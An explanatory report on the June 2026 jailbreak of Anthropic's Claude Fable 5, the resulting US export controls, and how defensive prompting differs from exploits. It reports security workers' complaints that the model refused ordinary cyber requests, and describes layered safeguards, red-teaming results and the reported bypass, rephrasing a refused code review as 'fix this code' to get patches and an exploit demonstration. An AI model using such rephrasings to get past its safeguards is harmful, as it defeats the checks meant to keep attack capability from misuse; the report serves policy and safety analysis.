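# When a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a deployed AI model, and how defenders' prompting is judged

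## What is a jailbreak, and what do a model's safeguards try to stop?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains something the developer meant them to block. NIST (2025), the US government's standards agency, similarly defines it as a prompting attack intended to "circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Safeguards are everything that limits misuse of a model: its training to refuse, the filters around it, the rules about who may use it, and the monitoring of how they use it.

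In June 2026 a report of one jailbreak led the US government to put export controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. Whether a jailbreak deserves such a response depends on what it unblocks and what the safeguards were meant to stop. In this case they were meant mainly to stop hacking.

### Some terms from software security

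An online shop might end the web address of each order page with the order number. If the shop's program doesn't check who is asking, a customer who changes the last digit could see a stranger's name and address. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. A tester who opens two accounts of her own and views one account's order from the other has a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is exploitable. A script that runs through every order number and saves the addresses is an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. The patch is the line or two of code that adds the missing check.

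Strictly speaking, the tester's demonstration is also a small exploit, because it uses the flaw. But people often take the word to imply an intent to attack. Brooklyn College's *Information Security*, a page of basic definitions, describes an exploit as a tool that misuses a vulnerability "to attack a system", which the tester isn't doing.

Some security work is dual use, meaning it is useful for both defence and attack. Anthropic's post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards gives the example of scanning a codebase for vulnerabilities, which defenders need to do but which can also be the first step of an attack. A defender and an attacker can word the request in exactly the same way.

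### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, describes the two models as configurations of the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available, with safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It released Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme giving vetted organisations access to its strongest models for defensive security work.

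The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is therefore a little misleading. Fable 5 still has the capabilities, and only its safeguards keep users from reaching them. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks made this point in SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, calling such protections "speed bumps rather than barricades". A good enough jailbreak of Fable 5 would in effect give its user Mythos 5.

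Judging by Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 against Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, the safeguards mainly withhold skill at turning flaws into attacks. Given known flaws in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's protections removed, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The gap was much smaller when the models had to reproduce an already discovered vulnerability from a description (83.8% against 78.1%). It was in between when they had to find flaws without a description: Mythos 5 caused a memory-safety crash in 80.0% of the targets and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%.

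### What happens to a request

Suppose a user asks Fable 5 to write the script that collects the shop's addresses. The first obstacle is the model's own training. Developers train a model to decline harmful requests by giving it examples of refusals and rewarding answers that human or AI graders prefer. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on harmful requests from 16 policy areas, with no safeguards running around the model, 97.09% of the responses were harmless. The test used only single requests, while a determined attacker would try a long back-and-forth.

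A second system monitors the model in two stages while it works. First, a probe, which is a very simple detector that uses little compute, screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer. The probe sends anything suspicious to a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic trained the classifier on forbidden exchanges, variations made to resemble jailbreaks, and attacks that automated red-teamers generated.

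Safeguards monitor the whole conversation. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs of a benchmark in which models try to build exploits for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The flags came after an average of 27 turns, so a block can evidently come partway through the work.

When a classifier fires in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 takes over the request and the app tells the user. Companies that connect their software directly to Fable 5 get a block and a stated reason, unless they have opted in to the same fallback. Because the classifiers fired consistently across its cyber tests, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion depends on the classifiers firing, which a jailbreak is meant to prevent.

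The last safeguard is monitoring. Anthropic announced at launch that it would keep all traffic on both models for 30 days, partly to catch new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, each of which may look harmless on its own.

None of these layers is reliable, so developers use several, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists the layers' weaknesses. Training a model to refuse changes its behaviour but not its capabilities, so a request may still succeed if the user rephrases it or splits it into steps. Classifiers built on language models also tend to miss a task that the user has split into harmless-looking pieces or spread across several accounts. Probes may fail on examples unlike those they were trained on. Human reviewers handle ambiguous cases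 better, but they are slow and there are few of them.

If two filters each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. Real layers probably do worse because their mistakes overlap. Wording that seems innocent enough to get past the model's training may also get past the classifier. An attacker still has to get past every layer without leaving a pattern that somebody notices in the following month.

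### The safety margin

A classifier that tried to block only dangerous requests would let some of them through by mistake. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless as well, and calls this extra band the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get an answer, so the classifiers also block some harmless requests, which are called false positives. Anthropic wrote in its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) that it had made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch.

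Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories, and the margin runs mostly through the third.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
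| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many, block a large share as safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow; a block is likely to be a false positive |

Searching for vulnerabilities appears in two rows of the table. Which row a given search belongs in depends on what other companies' models could have found, and that can hardly be determined from the request, before anyone has seen the flaw. The 30 June post makes the distinction less clear by giving vulnerability finding as an example of an ambiguous request, a category that the classifiers block separately from the margin. The edge of the margin is therefore least clear for the activity that the June jailbreak unblocked.

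At launch, Anthropic said that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure is an average over all users, and security workers triggered the safeguards far more often. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complained in a post that SC Media quoted: "It rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related." Anthropic had expected complaints, conceding in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that "some benign requests" might "end up being blocked initially". Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for the successor model, Fable 5.1, which still had fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch.

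### Three kinds of jailbreak

With a margin in place, a user can get past the classifier without obtaining anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks only probably harmless requests that the classifier blocked as a precaution. For example, the owner of the online shop asks Fable 5 to look over her own code for missing checks, and the classifier blocks the request. She rephrases it until it gets through, which counts as a jailbreak. The model then points out the order-number flaw, which a weaker model would also have found, and she can fix it to make her shop safer.

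A narrow jailbreak unblocks one behaviour. Many minor jailbreaks are narrow, so the word "harmful" is added where it applies. A narrow harmful jailbreak might get the model to write the address-collecting script for this one type of flaw, but fail on every other forbidden request. The attacker would have a useful script, but would need a new jailbreak for a different kind of forbidden task.

A universal jailbreak is a single method that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. The same method that got the model to write the script would also get it to write ransomware, or a program that spreads itself between computers. Anthropic considers this kind the most worrying because it allows harm on a larger scale without a new jailbreak for each task.

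This three-way division is Anthropic's own. In the System Card of 9 June, the company distinguished only task-specific jailbreaks from universal ones. It added the minor kind in its post of 30 June, the same post in which it judged every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far to be minor. The distinction is sensible, as the shopkeeper's case shows. But the developer decides where the margin lies, and therefore which jailbreaks count as minor, so an outsider has reason to look at what the model produced before accepting the label.

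### Red-teaming, and why it finds jailbreaks

Most of what is known about a model's jailbreaks comes from red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find and fix its weaknesses. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues trace the term to the US military of the 1960s, whose "red team" represented the Soviet Union. They also compared six red-teaming exercises on AI models and found little in common. Some used hand-picked experts, some used crowds of volunteers or paid workers, and some used other language models. There was no standard for what to report afterwards. Readers therefore learn very little from hearing that a company has red-teamed its model unless they also know who attacked it, with what access and for how long.

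A similar mix of people finds vulnerabilities in ordinary software. *The Patch Factory*, a chart from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, shows them coming from in-house testers, outside researchers, government-sponsored research and criminals. For Fable 5, the System Card and the later posts describe the first three fairly fully.

Anthropic built an automated attacker from an older model without the usual training to refuse. The attacker had up to 400 turns to complete a short offensive task, and could go back and try again whenever it was blocked. It completed 5% of the tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards.

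In a public contest with cash rewards, run with the testing company Gray Swan, participants made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found two task-specific jailbreaks and no universal one. These results are weaker evidence than they look, partly because the public contest used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards rather than Fable 5. A private contest on Fable 5 drew only 2,000 submissions, none successful. Contestants also could not automate their attacks on a large scale or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might.

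Outside firms had mixed results, again mostly on the modified Opus 4.8. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get it to produce ransomware and failed. Trajectory Labs got it to exploit a Firefox vulnerability. Adapting the method to the launch version of the safeguards took five days. After the model's return, Anthropic gave independent researchers a formal channel by opening a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

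The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got the furthest. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes use it to get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a complete one. They were still improving the jailbreak when Fable 5 went on sale.

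Skilled people will probably find a bypass like this if they attack a model for long enough. Anthropic calls full robustness "probably impossible", and wrote in the System Card that it expected its classifiers to hold for "several days of continuous attack" by leading experts. It released Fable 5 before the British tests were finished, reasoning that if a jailbreak is slow and costly to build, there is time to detect it before anyone uses it at scale.

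## Why was Claude Fable 5 taken offline in June 2026?

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June, three days after its release. A few hours earlier, the US Commerce Department had forbidden the company to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. The department's reasons for the order are harder to establish. Officials explained it mostly through unnamed sources and posts on X, and some of their stated reasons have little to do with the jailbreak.

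### Before the launch

Officials were already worried about who could use Anthropic's strongest models. In April, the company gave an earlier version of Mythos to a few large US companies through Project Glasswing, and then let in more organisations. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that it first threatened export controls over a case of this kind. A source close to Anthropic said the company revoked the access without needing the threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls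 before Fable 5 came out.

On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. But several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said officials had told Anthropic that this launch would be the scheme's first test.

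The two sides disagree about whether the government cleared the launch. Anthropic says it had explicit approval. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government had not objected. An administration official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and went ahead anyway. Anthropic did know this, and says it had acknowledged the possibility in its launch post.

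### From Amazon's test to the Commerce Department's letter

Soon after Fable 5 launched, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found prompts that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government too.

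Accounts differ on who started that conversation. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the finding during a White House call on another subject, and that officials urged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day, and stressed that the cyber capabilities of every leading lab's models worried him. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also cites a Politico account in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon's public statement is consistent with both accounts: a spokesperson said that it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that Amazon does not share the details.

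Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business wrote that these companies had also found the workaround, which would mean the evidence came from more than one report. Anthropic believed the government had heard of only one potential jailbreak.

Accounts of Friday 12 June also conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 pm Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. In the calls that followed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. His colleagues added that it was simple and that other models could do the same. Politico reported that Bessent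 told Amodei he was making a bad decision. Even by Anthropic's account, the two sides had more than four hours to talk before the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm.

Bloomberg obtained a copy of the private letter and quoted its central passage in a report that News Times ran as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" before supplying either model to "any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

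Bloomberg wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. A Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. The two reports are compatible because Lutnick named the danger covered by the regulation he cited but offered no facts to support it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Anthropic had to guess at the connection with the jailbreak, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, posted that evening, presented the jailbreak only as the company's understanding of what lay behind the order.

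### Why the order shut out everyone

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Lutnick applied this idea to the use of an AI model, which several lawyers think the rules do not allow. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to serve a French engineer in Paris or one working temporarily in Chicago, and to let its own foreign employees use the models.

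The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so at about 10 pm it cut off everyone's access to Fable 5, which it described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks in passing that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, but gives no evidence. Anthropic's explanation seems sufficient for Fable 5. It is a little less obviously sufficient for Mythos 5, which only a known list of organisations could use. But those organisations also employ foreigners, and the order made no exception for them.

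### The government's case

David Sacks, a White House adviser who had previously led its AI policy, gave the fullest account on the record in a post on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way round the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, Amodei declined, and the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks found the refusal strange for a company that had presented itself as putting safety first and had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

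There is a serious argument for taking the model offline. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too good at hacking for general release, then sold the same model to the public with safeguards. Within two days, a reputable company reported a way around them. Bessent had been following Mythos largely because attacks using it could threaten the global financial system, and officials could not yet know who else had found the bypass. A pause of a few days might have seemed minor by comparison. An official also told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. That partly answers Anthropic's objection that every model has jailbreaks, since a bypass matters more when the model is more capable.

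The argument is much weaker if the bypass did not reach those capabilities. Fox Business, citing administration officials, wrote that the bypass "opened the full cyber abilities" of the more advanced model, but nobody has published evidence for that. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns describe a more limited jailbreak that let Fable 5 write proofs of concept. Anthropic said the technique had found only a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", which other public models could find without any bypass. The company wrote that recalling models over findings like this one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it did so through a transparent process set out in law.

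Officials were also angry about how Anthropic had dealt with them. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's opening position was "no, we're not going to do anything". A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix the problem. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been hard to reach. An official told Fox Business that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat. The source close to Anthropic said that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

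Anthropic and the officials may disagree less than it seems about whether the company refused to make a fix. Anthropic told officials that the finding did not show a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Officials could easily have heard that as a refusal, while the company thought it was still discussing whether there was anything to fix. Anthropic also complained that it had received only "verbal evidence", but by that evening it had read a report that it believed to be the basis of the order, and according to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon had notified it before the government did.

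The jailbreak cannot explain the whole order. Mythos 5 was already running without the cyber safeguards, so Amazon's technique had nothing to bypass there, yet Lutnick restricted both models. Concern about who had access would explain this better. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the White House acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. If the suspicion was right, a better classifier on Fable 5 would not have addressed it. Nolan's summary of that report says the group used Amazon's jailbreak, but Albergotti wrote that it was unclear how the group got in. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

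### Eighteen days of talks

Senior Anthropic technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. By then more than 80 security executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

It is unclear what would have satisfied the government at this stage. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that an "attitude fix" might be enough instead. The talks had stalled by Tuesday, but on Thursday 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore both models and develop a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak poses a serious danger. If that report was accurate, the government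 had moved within a few days from wanting no jailbreaks at all to judging them by their severity.

The negotiators had also changed. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other officials while Amodei stayed in the background. People familiar with the talks credited this with reducing friction.

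Mythos 5 came back first. In a letter to Brown on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put their number at more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. The permission also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but Fable 5 stayed under the controls. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so restoring it first would have been strange if the jailbreak had been the only concern. The order makes more sense if officials cared mainly about who the users were.

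On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models end up with the wrong users. Officials' fears about jailbreaks had also mattered. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US lifts export restrictions on Anthropic’s Fable 5 AI model* that the key to reversing the order was reassuring the White House that bad actors would find it harder to get round the guardrails. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its partners at home and abroad.

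### The terms of the settlement

Anthropic listed its commitments in its 30 June post. Lutnick set out conditions in a letter of the same date, which Reuters saw. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises the letter. The table matches the commitments and conditions by subject.

| Subject | What Anthropic promised publicly | Conditions in Lutnick's letter |
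|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Early access for government testers to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help | Cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models |
| Jailbreaks and misuse | Investigate significant cases quickly, notify the government, share new safeguards for independent testing and provide threat reports before publication | Proactively detect and address security risks; report malicious activity to the government |
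| Joint research | Dedicated teams and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research | None reported |
| Industry standards | Help to develop a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation | Covered by the cooperation on protocols |

Most of these terms are loosely worded. Anthropic did not say how early the access would be, how much computing power it would provide, or what makes a jailbreak significant. It also described the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so outsiders cannot tell how much it conceded to get its models back. The published terms do not specify when a jailbreak would justify taking a model down again. Lutnick kept that decision for himself and can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if circumstances change.

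### Doubts about the motive

Many people suspected that there was another reason for the order. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Two days after the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic that "every passing day proves why that was the right move" (Fortune, 2026).

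Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, pointed to this dispute when he responded to the order, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*. Senator Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, said he was "a little skeptical" because of the administration's declared antipathy to Anthropic. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, thought the administration was right to treat advanced cyber capabilities as a national security issue, but he worried about the effect on defenders. Sacks and an unnamed White House official denied that the order was linked to the Pentagon dispute.

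Some officials' comments to reporters suggest that resentment played a part. "They screwed us," one told Axios, which reported that the officials' grievances also included Anthropic's use of a security expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". But hostility to one company does not explain everything. Two weeks later OpenAI, whose chief executive had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit, limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners at the administration's request. The cases differ somewhat, because Anthropic received an order after its launch rather than a request before it. Officials probably had a real worry about the models and were quicker to use a drastic measure because of the bad relationship.

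Sen. Mark Warner's later criticism was more about secrecy. On 4 August, he and four other Democratic senators sent the administration a letter, published with his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They acknowledged that the administration "may have been responding to real security concerns", but objected that it had negotiated the resolution "outside of public view". They asked how it would distinguish isolated jailbreaks from capabilities that create unacceptable risk, and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days.

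### What has come out since July

The most informative official statement came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Asked in Congress about Jassy's call, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model (S&P Global, 2026). He said assessing models is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's model-testing body.

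This would make the order better founded than it looked in June, but the government has not published the evaluation. The timing is also odd, because barely a day passed between Jassy's call and the letter. Either the evaluation was very quick or officials had begun it before Amazon found anything. The second explanation would fit reports that the National Security Agency already wanted controls. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could believe this and still think the model risky to spread widely, but it is hard to tell without seeing its reasoning.

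Amazon's report is not public either, and future decisions may be no easier to follow. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains that the June executive order keeps secret both the tests of a model's cyber capabilities and the threshold at which a model falls under the scheme. Developers will learn the threshold only "as appropriate".

Relations have nevertheless improved. In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's supply-chain designation as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights, though the company is still fighting a second designation under another law. In an interview for Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), published on 2 September, the Commerce Secretary said he now trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked." The public knows what he asked for mainly from reporters who saw his letters, and even their accounts differ. Reuters reported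 that Anthropic promised to "detect" security risks, while Bloomberg reported that it promised to "deter" them.

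## How does a defender's prompting differ from a harmful exploit?

Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, have both read Amazon's private report and described the experiment in public. Anthropic had asked Moussouris for her opinion. Both accounts say that the researchers got Fable 5 to find and patch software flaws by asking it to fix code. They differ slightly about a later step, in which the patches led to code that demonstrated an exploit.

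### What Amazon's researchers did

The researchers used two kinds of code. Some came from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and contained flaws that already had CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). The rest was new code in which the researchers had planted vulnerabilities. Moussouris gives the steps in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*:

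1. The researchers first gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus the request "review the code for security issues", which Fable 5 refused.
2. They asked the models to "fix this code". Fable 5 did so.
3. Through several manual steps, they turned the output into scripts that test the patches.

Testers like to use known flaws because they can check the answers. But a model may have seen a published CVE and its patch in training, so the planted flaws, which were new, probably guarded against memorisation.

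The researchers tested only for flaws that were already known. That is a reasonable way to find out whether a safeguard holds, but a poor way to measure what an attacker would gain. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), Moussouris said the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code.

In describing the last step, Moussouris stressed the human work, telling the newspaper that the process had several stages and produced test scripts that someone could turn into proofs of concept. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that in one case the model itself had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Both accounts could be right if the researchers led the model to that code step by step. But Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, mentioned only the finding of minor vulnerabilities and left out the demonstration, which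 is the part of the report that looks most like an attack.

### The same tasks on other models

Anthropic then tried the tasks on other models. It reported that "many less capable models" could identify the same vulnerabilities, and named three: its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For the exploit demonstration the result was stronger. Every model that Anthropic tried could produce it:

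- Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Kimi K2.7

Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model that Anthropic released in October 2025. Anyone could therefore have gotten this demonstration from it for about eight months before Fable 5 existed, and could still get it from a Chinese model that US export controls don't cover.

Anthropic wrote that "many" models could find the flaws and that "every model we tested" could exploit one of them, but it did not say whether Haiku 4.5 found them. It would not be surprising if fewer models could find the flaws than exploit one, because finding a simple flaw in a large codebase often takes more skill than showing that it works once its location is known.

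The post also omits details that an outsider would need to judge the comparison, such as the prompts, the number of attempts and any hints the models received. A model that finds a flaw once in fifty tries is much less useful than one that finds it every time. Anthropic's conclusion has some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the experts' open letter, had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute and told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

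Even if sound, the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. A worried official could reply that the researchers happened to try the technique on easy code and that someone else might try it on harder code. Fable 5 does have some extra skill to unlock, since Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 at finding undescribed flaws in Anthropic's tests.

Testers could settle this by taking code with a flaw that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 cannot, giving it to Fable 5 with the request "fix this code", and checking whether the patch removes the flaw. If it did, the technique would give attackers something new. None of the public accounts of Amazon's research describes such a test. Anthropic's statement that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" describes what Amazon's researchers obtained, and is weaker evidence about what others could obtain.

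### How a patch reveals the flaw

The online shop from earlier is a convenient example, because its flaw is in every textbook and takes one line to describe: the order page never checks who is asking. In simplified form, the program might look like this:

```
def show_order(customer, number):
    order = find_order(number)
    return order
```

The owner gives this to a model and types "fix this code". She doesn't say what is wrong, and may not know. To be of any use, the model has to notice that the program receives the customer's identity and then ignores it. It returns:

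```
def show_order(customer, number):
    order = find_order(number)
    if order.owner != customer:
        return "Not found"
    return order
```

The two added lines are the patch. Anyone who compares the versions can see that the old one did not check who owned an order, and that a customer of any shop still running it can read strangers' orders by changing the order number. The shop's owner needed to know this. But if her shop runs on open-source software, an attacker can download the same file, make the same request and learn the same thing, perhaps before any shop has installed the patch. Neither the shop's owner nor the attacker asked for a vulnerability. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) explains that a model has to find a flaw in order to fix it, so attackers could use the process too.

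The owner now wants to be sure that the patch works, so she asks for a test:

```
def test_orders_are_private():
    order = create_order(owner=alice)
    assert show_order(bob, order.number) == "Not found"
```

The test creates an order for Alice, requests it as Bob, and passes if Bob gets nothing. A careful developer runs it on both the old and patched versions. It should fail on the old version, where Bob receives Alice's order, and pass on the patched one. The failure confirms that the test checks the right thing, but it also shows that one customer can read another's order, so the same three lines are a proof-of-concept exploit.

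The test runs on the developer's own computer with two invented customers, so it is still not an attack on a real shop. An attacker would need an account at a live shop and a script that goes through the order numbers and saves the addresses. With this flaw, that is very little extra work.

Other flaws take much more work to get from a test to an exploit. Suppose a malformed image can corrupt a browser's memory. It is easy to write a test that opens the image and checks whether the browser crashes, but turning that crash into control of the computer takes rare skill. In Anthropic's Firefox tests, Mythos 5 had its largest lead over Opus 4.8 at this step. How much a test script helps an attacker therefore depends a lot on the flaw. Amazon's demonstration was probably at the easy end, since even Haiku 4.5 could produce it.

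Defenders have good reasons to want proofs of concept as well as patches. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* gives the example of Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure and tested Mythos on live code in critical parts of its own systems. The model could combine minor bugs and write proofs of concept to check whether an attacker could exploit them. A company with a long list of reported bugs needs to know which ones are exploitable to decide which to fix first.

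### Amazon's requests in Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic sorts cyber use into the four categories shown in the table in the first section, and its reasoning differs for each. Prohibited activities offer attackers far more than they offer defenders, though Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly do some of them, such as evading detection software. High-risk dual-use activities are everyday work for security professionals, and whether they are legitimate depends on who is doing them and with what permission. Low-risk dual-use activities tend to be defensive. Benign activities improve an organisation's security with "little-to-no chance for abuse".

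Anthropic has not published a placement of each step in Amazon's test. The placements below apply its list to Moussouris's account and its own.

| Step | Closest category | Intended treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Review the code for security issues" | Low-risk dual use, as other models could find these flaws | Allow many, block a large share as safety margin | Fable 5 refused |
| "Fix this code" | Benign, which includes fixing "simple or already identified vulnerabilities" | Allow | Fable 5 complied |
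| Scripts to test the patches | Not on the list, but close to debugging | Probably allow | Researchers made them from the output, partly by hand |
| Code demonstrating an exploit | High-risk dual use, which includes exploit development | Block | Fable 5 produced it in one case |

The first two rows look inconsistent because both requests require much the same work from the model. Researchers who write "fix this code" without naming a flaw are asking the model to find the flaw as well as repair it. Anthropic lists repairing flaws as benign, but searching for them as something to block fairly often. A classifier that labels the request as ordinary debugging will also allow the search.

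The last row is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's verdict. The company called the whole finding a "borderline case" that involved only routine defensive work. But it also wrote that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, because attackers can sometimes build them from a patch or a public report. Anthropic could answer that a demonstration that Haiku 4.5 could also produce is harmless. That seems right, but the list's exception for what other models can already do covers only finding vulnerabilities, not generating exploits.

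Anthropic published these categories after Fable 5's return and may have written them partly with Amazon's finding in mind, so they are better evidence of how it now wants the classifiers to behave than of what it intended on 9 June.

### Was it a bypass?

Moussouris says it was not. She thinks the prompts worked because they were requests for defensive work, and that finding, fixing and testing is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she called the result "the model working as intended". According to SC Media, the open letter's signatories similarly argued that the jailbreak enabled only secure code review.

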